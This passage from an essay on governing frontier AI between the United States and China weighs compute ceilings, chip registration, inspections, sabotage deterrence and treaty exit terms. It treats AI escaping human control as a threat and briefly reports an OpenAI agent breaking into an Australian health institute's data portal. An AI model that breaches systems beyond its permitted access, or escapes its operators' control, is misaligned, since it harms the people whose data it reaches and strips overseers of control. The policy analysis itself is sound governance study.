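Scher and colleagues want the ceiling mainly because they fear extinction. A government that doubts this danger would need other reasons, and Katzke and Futerman offer some in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race for superintelligence: that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and that states put their own survival first and understand what is at stake. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these assumptions, but they argue that anyone who holds them should fear the race itself.

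The race could start a war. If China expected an American system to neutralise its deterrent, it would have reason to attack the data centres before the system was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a strike it hoped to keep limited. The danger would be smaller if China had not noticed the project, but then the United States would have no race to win. American officials could try to hide the project, but it would probably be too big. China might also hold off attacking because it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close and neither side could spare time for safety.

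Racing also makes people more likely to lose control of the technology. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress, so a system could gain a decisive advantage only by improving very suddenly. Engineers would then have little time to adapt their methods of control, and a system they failed to control could defeat any army.

Finally, Katzke and Futerman fear that a race to defend liberal democracy against China might end it in the United States, because the few people who controlled such a system could overpower the rest of the American government.

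They conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustrative figures, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, then holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one in nine, so a state would need only a little trust in the other side to hold back.

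The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If that were 9 instead of 2, a state would hold back only if it thought the other side more likely than not to do the same. At 10 or above, no amount of trust would be enough. Katzke and Futerman set the value low because they expect the winner to face war, loss of control or a coup. Their argument would not persuade a president who believed that American engineers could control the system and finish it before China reacted, because that president would set the value much higher.

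The argument is still useful to a pluralist, because a government with any political doctrine can use most of it. War and loss of control threaten a one-party state as much as a democracy. No Chinese official could endorse the concern for liberal democracy as Katzke and Futerman present it, because they cite the power that Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin have accumulated as a warning. But any ruler can share part of this concern, the fear that a general or a company will get hold of an AI system strong enough to overthrow the government.

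### The compute ceiling, worked in full

A limit written for rival states could be a single sentence: no party may use more than a stated number of operations to train a model, or let anyone in its territory do so. Each government could justify this rule by concerns it already has.

| Concern | What a US government could say | What a Chinese government could say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| War | A Chinese breakthrough could cancel our nuclear deterrent. | An American breakthrough could cancel ours, which is smaller. |
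| Loss of control | An uncontrolled system could kill Americans wherever someone built it. | An uncontrolled system would threaten public security, and people must stay in charge of AI. |
| Power at home | No company or agency should be able to escape Congress, the courts and the voters. | No company or faction should be able to escape the Party's leadership. |
| Relative position | The rule stops China from overtaking us. | The rule stops the American lead from growing. |

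The two governments could state the first two concerns to each other, and even put them in a joint text. On war, Katzke and Futerman note that Chinese strategists already define stability as each power remaining vulnerable to the other. Even a leader who thinks fears of rogue AI are nonsense has reason to worry about war, because the more reliably AI obeys its owner, the more dangerous it is in a rival's hands.

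The American and Chinese governments could not share their reasons about domestic power. An American president might support a treaty because it protects competitive elections, and Xi might support it because it protects the Communist Party's leadership, but neither could support it for the other's reason. Each can still accept that the other has such a reason, just as governments with opposed constitutions can recognize that the others also want their armies to obey them.

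The reasons for signing that are based on relative position conflict with each other. If the ceiling mainly helps either the United States or China, the other has been outbargained. Each government might sign because it thinks it has the better deal, which would make the agreement a fragile modus vivendi.

The ceiling does fairly well on the coexistence test. It serves safety from violence, it applies whatever the regime, and each side has its own reasons to accept it. But a training run in Texas does not by itself hurt anyone in Shanghai. A party will think the rule governs conduct that endangers other states only if it believes that models above the ceiling could be used in a devastating attack or could escape control. That is a belief about facts, and people of any political morality can hold it or reject it. Donald Trump rejected it when he dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity.

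Reciprocity is more doubtful. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 existing models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. Their draft agreement would let companies keep running these models, so the country with the best ones on the day of signing would stay ahead. China objected to the 1963 test ban on similar grounds. The United States could also object, since the draft would end a contest it is winning. Scher and colleagues admit that the draft gives up the American lead. The terms are unequal for other countries. India, for example, would accept the same ceiling as the United States and China but would have no vote on changing it.

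Some of the draft's wording also requires more agreement than the ceiling does. In the preamble, the parties declare themselves alarmed that superintelligence would lead to the deaths of all people. Under another clause, anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build it. A government that wanted the ceiling only to prevent war would have to endorse a theory it may not accept. Scher and colleagues expect some states to support a halt for other reasons, so they could remove both passages with little loss.

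The draft is also out of date. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models could do little to speed up AI research, so their draft concentrated on training and left people fairly free to use those models. By June 2026, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Scher and colleagues had warned that once models could automate much of AI development, states would have to control how people run them as well as how they train them. Such a rule would affect ordinary business much more, and rival states would find it harder to accept.

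### Registering chips

A state has little reason to register its chips unless it already accepts the ceiling on training. Seventeen H100s in a university hospital don't endanger other countries. They matter only because someone could link many such clusters to train a forbidden model, so registration counts as a rule of coexistence only because it supports the ceiling. It serves the goal of reliable agreements by giving each side a reason to believe that the other is complying.

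Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip limit to fit the ceiling. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, far more than hobbyists spend. They estimate that a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Even if someone hid a cluster just under the limit, using it to break the ceiling would be impractical.

A government can accept this duty only if it believes that its rival might cheat and that telling the rival where its own chips are will not make it much less secure. The second is hard to believe. An American or Chinese general could see the register as a list of targets, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that states could more easily disable chips gathered at a few known sites.

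The duty is the same for every regime, but states would carry it out differently. Washington might have to compensate private owners if it took their chips, while Beijing could probably move chips with less legal trouble. The draft would let owners keep ownership of their chips and use them remotely, which should reduce the difference.

### Restricting research

The ceiling would soon lose its effect if researchers kept finding better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year. On that trend, a model as good as DeepSeek-V3 would fit under the ceiling within about a year of its release. The parties could cut the ceiling to a third of its level every year, but after four years it would be 1/81 of its original level, which 16 H100s could reach in about nine days. States would then have to watch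 small groups of chips all over the world or restrict the research.

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would bar parties from allowing anyone to fund, teach or publish prohibited AI research. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal. The agreement's technical body would decide which research was prohibited and which was only "controlled", meaning that governments must monitor it.

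A state that accepts this duty has to believe that the ideas themselves are dangerous to other states. That belief is defensible, because a method published in Toronto is available in Shenzhen the same day, whereas a data centre stays where it is. The rule is also reciprocal on paper, but it would demand different things of different regimes. American courts protect publication strongly. In 1979 the US government sued *The Progressive* over a planned article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and dropped the case after others published similar material. A Chinese government that already censors publications would find the ban easier to impose, but it might resist the draft's provision for American officials to question its scientists.

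The vagueness of the duty is a bigger obstacle. A ceiling on the number of operations is definite, but experts could argue for months about whether a paper "materially" advances superintelligence, and each government would suspect the other of approving its own laboratories' work. A narrower rule could forbid only methods designed to evade the ceiling, so the governments would need to agree less about where AI is heading. But ordinary progress would still make the ceiling less effective, and they would have to renegotiate the number often.

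### Clauses that need a shared political morality

If an American negotiator proposed that models below the ceiling must respect democratic values, the clause would fail the coexistence test for two reasons. A chatbot that praises one-party rule to its own country's citizens endangers no other state, and only governments that hold a particular view of legitimate rule could carry out the duty as intended.

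In 2019 the G20, which includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, nevertheless endorsed AI principles under which developers and users should respect "human rights and democratic values". The principles were easy to endorse because they were not binding and each government could read the phrase as it liked. China, for example, describes its own system as a form of democracy. Under a binding treaty, someone would have to decide whether a Chinese model complied, and governments would then quarrel over what the phrase meant.

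A Chinese proposal could fail in the same way. China's 2023 rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. China can apply these rules at home without breaking any rule of coexistence. But if a treaty required American companies to apply them in the United States, the US government would be helping to protect the Chinese Communist Party from criticism.

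A rule about speech could still count as a rule of coexistence if it protected jurisdiction without defining which opinions are acceptable. For example, two governments could promise not to use AI to impersonate each other's officials or to run covert campaigns in each other's politics. They would not need to agree on what is true or on how people should choose their leaders, though each would probably suspect the other of cheating.

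### The duty not to harm other states

States already have a legal duty that might limit AI without a new treaty. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. The United States and Canada took the dispute to arbitrators, who ruled in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. The arbitrators also made the smelter limit its emissions.

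In an advisory opinion in July 2025, the International Court of Justice applied a broader version of this duty to the climate. It held that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system. They have to regulate private companies as well as their own activities, and they can't use a lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse for delay.

This duty suits rivals because it comes from respect for each other's territory and binds every kind of government. It also shows how a state can be answerable for what a private AI company does. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission extended the duty to unlikely disasters, in draft articles that count a low probability of disastrous harm as a risk states must work to prevent. But those articles cover only harm with physical consequences, and states have never turned them into a treaty.

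The duty is much weaker where the harm has not yet happened. At Trail, farmers could point to damaged fields. In the climate case, the judges could rely on decades of measurements and on scientific reports that governments had approved. There is no such record for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people. That figure is alarming, but most of the researchers put the chance below 10 per cent.

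Due diligence doesn't set a numerical limit either. The United States could say it meets the standard by having companies test their models, and nothing in the law would establish that it also had to stop them at 10²⁴ operations. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so another state would struggle to bring a case against either. Compensation, the usual remedy after a breach, would be useless after a large enough catastrophe.

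The duty fits smaller dangers better. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health institute's data portal in June 2026, Australia could identify the intrusion and the company. A series of such cases might persuade states that careful supervision of AI is a legal obligation, but they would still need to agree on a ceiling separately.

### A coalition that seeks a lead

The main alternative to a limit between rivals is for democracies to win. Dario Amodei proposed this in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly, secure its own supply of chips and deny chips to its adversaries. It would use its advantage to gain "robust military superiority" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman) and would offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. Adversaries would eventually find it better to join than to compete. Amodei hoped for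 an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

He kept the main idea in a January 2026 essay. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes his view that China was several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, so there was no reason to help it during the critical period. According to The Decoder, he also favoured using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", provided democracies did not become like them.

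By September 2026 Amodei was also asking companies to slow down. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reports that other major developers backed him, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) names OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, among them. In EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, published in December, Amodei says that a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined. However, he doubts that it would last and prefers to combine national regulation with measures such as chip export controls. He has moved towards coordination but still aims for a lead.

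There is a serious case for the coalition. The coalition doesn't need China's consent or trust. If an agreement failed, democracies would be much safer if they had kept their lead than if they had given it up. A comfortable lead could also give a developer time to stop and test its systems. If someone is going to have overwhelming power, people have reason to prefer a government that voters and courts can restrain.

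However, it may not provide much time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A coalition would gain little safety from its lead without pausing, but it would lose that lead if it paused for longer than this.

Critics also doubt that China would let itself fall permanently behind without acting first. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, argues that the strategy is against American security interests, whatever its ethics. Katzke and Futerman's argument about war applies to the strategy too, since a rival that expects permanent inferiority has a reason to act early. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination, and why people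 should expect to control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national power.

Some of the criticism is about tone. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), objects that Amodei's September essay called China a "grave danger" while asking for its cooperation. Current Affairs accuses him of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. These complaints matter less than what he proposes. American presidents called the Soviet Union much worse and still signed arms treaties with it, but none of those treaties required Moscow to accept permanent American superiority.

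The coalition cannot also serve as a rule of coexistence, because it would be a purposive association and would offer China a place only if China gave up the contest. A pluralist need not object to democracies arming themselves to keep a balance of power, but "robust military superiority" would end that balance and the protection it gives states outside the coalition.

The two policies can overlap for a time. A moderate American lead in AI could give China a reason to accept a limit on frontier AI, much as fear of American engineering helped persuade Soviet leaders to sign the 1972 treaty on missile defence. But the lead would also make Americans less willing to offer a limit, and they would have little reason to offer one once the lead looked decisive.

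### What a thin limit leaves untouched

A government could comply fully with the compute ceiling and still use AI to monitor its whole population. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, describe how AI helps states monitor people and tailor propaganda to each person's weaknesses. They cite China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the country's north-west, and add that democracies use similar surveillance tools. Much of this needs far less computing power than the ceiling allows, and the draft would leave existing models in use.

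The draft might even make repression easier in some ways. Its technical body would normally approve sales of AI chips between members, including sales to a government that wanted them for its police. No member would have to sell, but the agreement would not support a member that refused on moral grounds. States would also have to keep track of certain researchers, which a repressive government could use as a pretext for watching its critics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger of abuse but argue that the present course is worse, because superintelligence could give a handful of people permanent control over everyone else.

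A solidarist can therefore object that the people who most need protection from AI would get none from the treaty. Democratic governments would work closely with the officials who run the surveillance, and might join Bull's "conspiracy of silence" to protect the agreement.

Pluralists would answer that victims of surveillance also have an interest in preventing war or catastrophe. A clause on surveillance would not help them if it made their government refuse to sign. The US Congress made a similar demand in 1974, when it tied normal trade with the Soviet Union to free emigration. Moscow rejected the trade agreement, and the number of Jews allowed to leave fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to 13,000 in 1975, though other disputes probably contributed.

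A thin treaty also does not oblige anyone to be silent. A democracy could sign the ceiling and still refuse to sell surveillance equipment, give refuge to dissidents and condemn their persecutors. In 1975 the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act, a separate political declaration that included human rights, while its arms agreements with the United States remained in force. Soviet dissidents formed groups to monitor whether their government kept its promises. The authorities imprisoned many of them, but critics at home and abroad could cite the declaration.

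This answer is weaker if AI makes repression permanent. Robert Jackson defended non-intervention partly because it leaves people free to win their own liberty, and they have sometimes done so when soldiers refused to fire on a crowd. Amodei warns that automated weapons might obey orders that soldiers would refuse, and that AI could work out the most private details of every citizen's life. People under a government with these tools might never get the chance to win their liberty.

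A pluralist could reply that the ceiling would slow improvements in the general-purpose systems that a future tyrant would need. No government would have to acknowledge this benefit when signing. But the benefit depends on how much repression is already possible with the models that the ceiling leaves in use, and police can keep finding new uses for those models.

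## Inspection, enforcement and ending the agreement

A government that accepts a limit on training compute must still check whether its rival is complying, decide how to deal with countries that never signed, and judge when the limit can be lifted. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an international AI agreement into its rules, the institutions that enforce them, and the technical means of checking compliance, such as chip tracking and inspections. It assesses only whether the technical means could work and leaves out friction over law, commerce and sovereignty. Between rival states, that friction could cause an agreement to fail even if the technology worked perfectly.

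### Inspectors on a rival's soil

Each side has to check that the other is using its declared data centres as it says it is, and that it has no large undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods that could reinforce each other. The table groups them and adds on-site inspection.

| Method | What it provides | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
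| Security features inside chips | A record of what the chips have done | Unsolved technical problems; states may have to replace older chips |
| Devices attached to chips (two methods) | Separate measurements of data traffic or power use | Engineers have yet to build and test much of the technology |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews (two methods) | Accounts from people who know the project | Results depend on the staff's loyalty and honesty |
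| National intelligence | Evidence a state can gather without the other's help | Other countries cannot easily confirm it |
| On-site inspection | A direct look at buildings and chips | Needs many people and is not continuous |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they do not think states could yet rely on the chips and devices. They also considered only projects that use thousands of chips for months. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires states to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 leading chips, a requirement that would be much harder to check.

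States could start by relying on human inspectors and informants. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now and finds that it has the strongest precedent, mainly in nuclear safeguards. Interviews and whistleblowers can also help check compliance with promises that instruments can't measure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a loosely worded safety commitment.

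Foreign inspectors can enter a data centre without breaching non-intervention if the host state invites them. The rule forbids forcible or dictatorial interference, and a state that invites inspectors is using its authority over its own territory. Under a 1987 treaty banning medium-range missiles, Soviet inspectors spent years outside a rocket plant in Utah while Americans watched one at Votkinsk in Russia. Inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Neither government had to approve of the other's constitution. Iraq, by contrast, accepted inspection under duress after its defeat in 1991, and the United States and Britain bombed it when it stopped cooperating.

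Inspections under the draft treaty would depend largely on consent. A country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site and could reject individual members of the team. But the Executive Council would have to approve each such inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. This protects sovereignty, but it could prevent an inspection when the other side most needs to know whether a violation has occurred. Baker and colleagues note, however, that states could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

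Secrecy is a more serious obstacle than sovereignty. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing enough to endanger the state. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about monitoring limits on superintelligence because a project to build it would need huge, visible data centres, which states could keep apart from their military computing. Their argument is weaker if armed forces come to depend on the same general-purpose models as everyone else.

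Two of the draft's provisions go further than inspection. One would have governments offer asylum to people who report violations, and would forbid those people's own countries to punish them. China would dislike this, and so might the United States, which prosecutes officials who leak secrets. The clause is easier to defend as a way of making an agreement reliable than as a right to free speech, so it should cover only reports about the agreement. The other provision would allow the Council to switch off chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. This would let foreigners stop what a rival is doing, rather than only report it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

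Inspection by consent is compatible with coexistence. Each government needs only to prefer being inspected to not knowing what the other is doing.

### How much checking self-interest requires

Suppose an agreement is worth *V* to a state and cheating would gain it *G*. Inspectors detect cheating with probability *p*, and detection ends the agreement. A state that complies keeps *V*, while a state that cheats gets *G* + (1 − *p*)*V* on average, because it keeps *V* only if inspectors miss the cheating. Complying is better when *pV* is greater than *G*.

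Suppose *V* is 100, in invented units. If cheating gains the state 30, inspectors need a better than 30 per cent chance of catching it, and if the gain rises to 90, they need a better than 90 per cent chance. Once the gain exceeds 100, even certain detection won't deter the state.

Several imperfect inspection methods can together give a high chance of detecting a violation. If each had a 50 per cent chance of detecting it and they failed independently, three together would detect it 87.5 per cent of the time and four about 94 per cent. A government that could hide a violation from one method might also be able to hide it from another, so the real figure would probably be lower.

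The third case is the worrying one for AI. If a lead could be decisive, the state that gained it would no longer need its rival's restraint, so it would lose little if the agreement ended. *G* would then exceed *V*. Adding penalties would help only if the state still cared about them. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects reputation to be the main reason for great powers to comply if they cannot shut down each other's chips. But he adds that reputation is most valuable when states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, and that it is uncertain whether they will.

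The model is too simple in several ways, most importantly in assuming that a state that cheats keeps its gain even if inspectors catch it. If they caught it before it gained anything, and the agreement then ended, cheating would be worth (1 − *p*)(*G* + *V*) on average. A state would comply if *p* were greater than *G*/(*G* + *V*). With *V* at 100, a chance of detection above 75 per cent would then be enough to deter cheating even for a gain of 300. An inspection system for AI should therefore aim to find a forbidden training run while it is under way, even if that means less certainty about small violations.

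The model also treats cheating as beneficial to the state that cheats. If a race is as dangerous as Katzke and Futerman think, *G* would be small or negative. A state that believed this would have little reason to cheat, and inspections would mainly reassure it that its rival believed it too. On their argument, verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

Detection does not always end an agreement. The United States stayed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after finding a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that the treaty prohibited. A state that expects its violations to be tolerated has less to fear from being caught. Ministries within a government can also disagree about whether cheating is worthwhile. A defence ministry may see a large gain in a secret project that the finance ministry would call a waste.

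The calculation requires rivals to hold fairly similar beliefs about how dangerous the technology is and how much a lead is worth, but not to share a political morality. If either government thinks cheating would win it lasting dominance, better inspection can deter that government only by catching the attempt early.

### Companies and published models

Private companies build most frontier AI, but they don't sign treaties. A government that promised to stay below a ceiling would break that promise if it let a company exceed the ceiling, so Scher and colleagues would require each state to stop anyone within its jurisdiction from doing so. Each state would also need an agency that could penalise companies and researchers.

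This rule reaches deep into a country's economy, but it has ordinary precedents. Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments also inspect private plants for their own reasons. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

The danger of leaving private actors unchecked became clear in 2004, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. Pakistan's government said it had not authorised the sales, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him. That April the UN Security Council required every state to pass and enforce laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from private groups.

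A pluralist can accept such a duty because it follows from jurisdiction. If other states may not enter a country to stop a dangerous company, they can fairly expect that country's government to do so. The treaty should specify the result each government must achieve and leave the methods to national law.

A one-party state may find it easier to control its companies, but that doesn't make it more trustworthy. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then ran a large secret weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Tight control can help a state keep its promise or hide a violation. In the United States, a company can lobby to loosen the rules, but its employees and competitors are more likely to complain in public.

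Responsibility is harder to assign when a project crosses borders. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. They propose making each government responsible for the part on its own territory. This suits a society of separate jurisdictions, but it works only if all three governments belong to the agreement.

Once a company has published a model's weights, its government can't recall the copies. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Scher and colleagues accept that states could not stop people from using models already released. They would limit only large-scale further training, which still needs many chips.

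A state can promise to prevent future releases of models that both sides consider dangerous, but it cannot undo past releases. If governments concluded that a published model was itself a serious danger, the ceiling on training would do little about it, and they would have to regulate its use. This obstacle is technical, so even two governments with identical political values would face it.

### Countries that never agreed

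A treaty normally creates no duties for a state that has not accepted it. Yet Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China alone stopped developing frontier AI, the next closest country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their draft treaty therefore deals at length with states that have not joined.

First, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines for making them, to non-members. This refusal would have great force because the supply chain is concentrated. By the authors' account, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential to producing them. China has its own emerging supply chain, but it would be a member.

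States are generally free to choose whom they trade with. In 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not breach the customary rule of non-intervention, though it did break a friendship treaty between the two countries. Members that refused to sell AI chips to a country outside the agreement could likewise argue that they were only declining to help it do something they had given up themselves.

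The draft goes beyond this. It would also require authorisation to sell non-members almost any modern chip, including the kinds in phones, and it says that only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Members that refuse to trade are governing their own conduct, but the ownership clause imposes a rule on countries that never consented to it. Those countries could gain access by joining, though they would have no vote on the Council. The bargain is unequal, as the nuclear one is, but it holds the United States and China to the same limits as everyone else.

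Taiwan is a further difficulty, because China claims it and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements, under which it accepts international inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This would allow inspections without settling the dispute over sovereignty.

If export controls failed, members could impose sanctions, freeze assets, deny visas and appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, a member could sabotage a project, seize its chips or attack its data centres. The draft calls these measures "Protective Actions" and classes them as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. It forbids using them to take territory or change a regime, and an attacking state would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop.

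Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers would also allow a state to act against an attack that is about to begin. Training a model is neither an actual nor an imminent attack. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that it said would produce nuclear weapons, and the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Those strikes show that strong states will attack a programme they fear, but not that other states accept a right to do so.

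The best reply is that nobody could wait for a superintelligence to attack first, which would be a good argument if the danger were clear and close. But the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, even though companies had trained dozens of models above the ceiling by 2025 without catastrophe. A country outside the agreement could become a target for repeating what American and Chinese companies had already done. The Council would review each attack, but since it decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself.

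The export controls can therefore be part of a rule of coexistence, so long as members only withhold their own goods and let others join on fair terms. The claimed right to use force is closer to rule by the strong. Members could instead ask the Security Council to act, since every UN member has agreed to carry out its binding decisions. The Council might be slow, and any of its five permanent members could veto action. That is a real drawback if Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, but a private agreement between two great powers does not give them authority over other states.

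### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states may restrain each other without a treaty, because a country that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

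They say rivals could respond in stages, starting with spying and moving on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally strikes on data centres or power plants. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They argue that the arrangement requires only a shared recognition of the situation, not lengthy negotiations. They sharply criticise voluntary pauses, because armed forces want the abilities a pause would forbid and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

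Rivals that deter each other through fear of sabotage form what Bull calls a system of states, with no rule binding either side. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend steps that would make it more like a society. Rivals would make clear which responses they considered more serious than others, build data centres away from cities and agree not to fortify them. The threat of sabotage would also give each side leverage to demand inspections, which could show that a data centre was only running ordinary services. Those understandings could be rules of coexistence, although states would accept them mainly out of fear.

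The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest when a state must decide whether to attack. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state practising this kind of deterrence would have to strike first, on its own judgement that a rival's project had become too dangerous. If China damaged an American data centre because it misread a training run, Americans would see an unprovoked attack.

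Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of war in such a world as high and are unsure how stable it would be. Security around AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to monitor the projects and interfere. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

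Sabotage of this kind is not self-defence in the usual legal sense. Between the United States and China it resembles a rough balance of power, since each could harm the other's projects. Smaller countries would have no such protection. Brazil, for example, could do little to stop an American or Chinese project, though either of those governments could probably stop a Brazilian one. Hendrycks and colleagues would also deny AI chips to "rogue actors", which they say include terrorists and "small pariah states". The countries that control the chips would presumably decide which states are pariahs.

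Under the draft treaty, countries would know in advance what could provoke an attack, which is an advantage over deterrence by sabotage. But strong states that rely on sabotage are more candid, since they don't present their wishes as a law for everyone. Barnett and Scher ask what might turn such a standoff into a verified agreement. Fear could bring the two great powers to negotiate, much as it did in the Cold War, but other countries would still not have consented.

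### When to lift the limit

Most proposals to limit AI development treat the limit as temporary, but few specify how it would end. Finke surveyed eight earlier agreements, including the Washington naval treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Paris climate agreement and the ozone treaties. None set conditions for ending the treaty as a whole, and they mainly covered how a single state could leave.

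He proposes four criteria for judging a condition that would relax a limit on AI:

- Accuracy: it reflects whether the danger has really fallen, even if companies or governments try to influence the answer.
- Preservation of sovereignty: states keep a plausible way out if their own assessment changes.
- Verifiability: everyone can tell when the parties have met it.
- Precedent: something similar has worked before.

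Finke ranks them in that order, and they often conflict. A calendar date is easy to verify but gives no information about danger. A long period without accidents is also fairly easy to verify, but it would be weak evidence that much more powerful systems were safe. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an accident on purpose.

He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. These would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and "catastrophic societal developments". If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it expire.

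After extraordinary events, a party could leave earlier by giving four months' notice. Finke chose this period by imagining that a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips to match the leaders and began building a data centre to house them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre had taken about four months, so a member that gave notice at once would still have time to stay ahead. If no outsider could catch up, he would omit the right to withdraw.

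That last suggestion seems unwise. A government that feared for its survival would leave whether or not the text allowed it, and notice at least gives the others a warning. Finke supports the idea partly by citing the relative success of the Washington treaty, but that treaty let members leave, and it ended after Japan gave notice.

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would have no end date, and a state would have to give twelve months' notice before leaving. It would also have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and it could face attack if it later tried to build superintelligence. These terms would deter states from leaving to race ahead on AI. They would also make consent much less meaningful, and a cautious government might refuse to join an agreement it could leave only by giving up this hardware.

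A fixed-term agreement deters cheating less as its end approaches. Suppose a five-year agreement is worth 20 a year to a state, or 100 in all. At the start, deterring the state from cheating for a gain of 30 requires a better than 30 per cent chance of detection. In the last year the state has only 20 left to lose, so on the simple model no inspection could deter the same cheating. The parties can avoid this if they expect to renew, which is a good reason to negotiate renewal well before the deadline.

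Finke's most important observation is that the parties can accurately judge whether the danger has passed only if they agree on why they limited AI, as well as on the limit itself. States can sign a treaty for different reasons, but those reasons matter when they later decide whether it has achieved its purpose.

If researchers found a reliable way to make advanced AI obey its operators, the United States and China could accept every experimental result and still disagree about lifting the ceiling. An American government that signed because it feared losing control of AI could say that the problem was solved, while a Chinese government that signed because it feared an American superweapon could say that the danger had grown, since an obedient system would make a better weapon.

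Any such decision depends partly on facts, such as whether a method of control works. Scientists from both countries can test this, and neither country has to change its politics to accept the result. Finke expects beliefs about the risks to converge as the risks become more apparent, and suggests surveying American and Chinese experts to find out where they already agree.

Calculation can estimate a risk, but how much risk is acceptable is a judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Rivalry can push the acceptable risk much higher. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America holds back. A government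 that cared above all about its own survival would build it.

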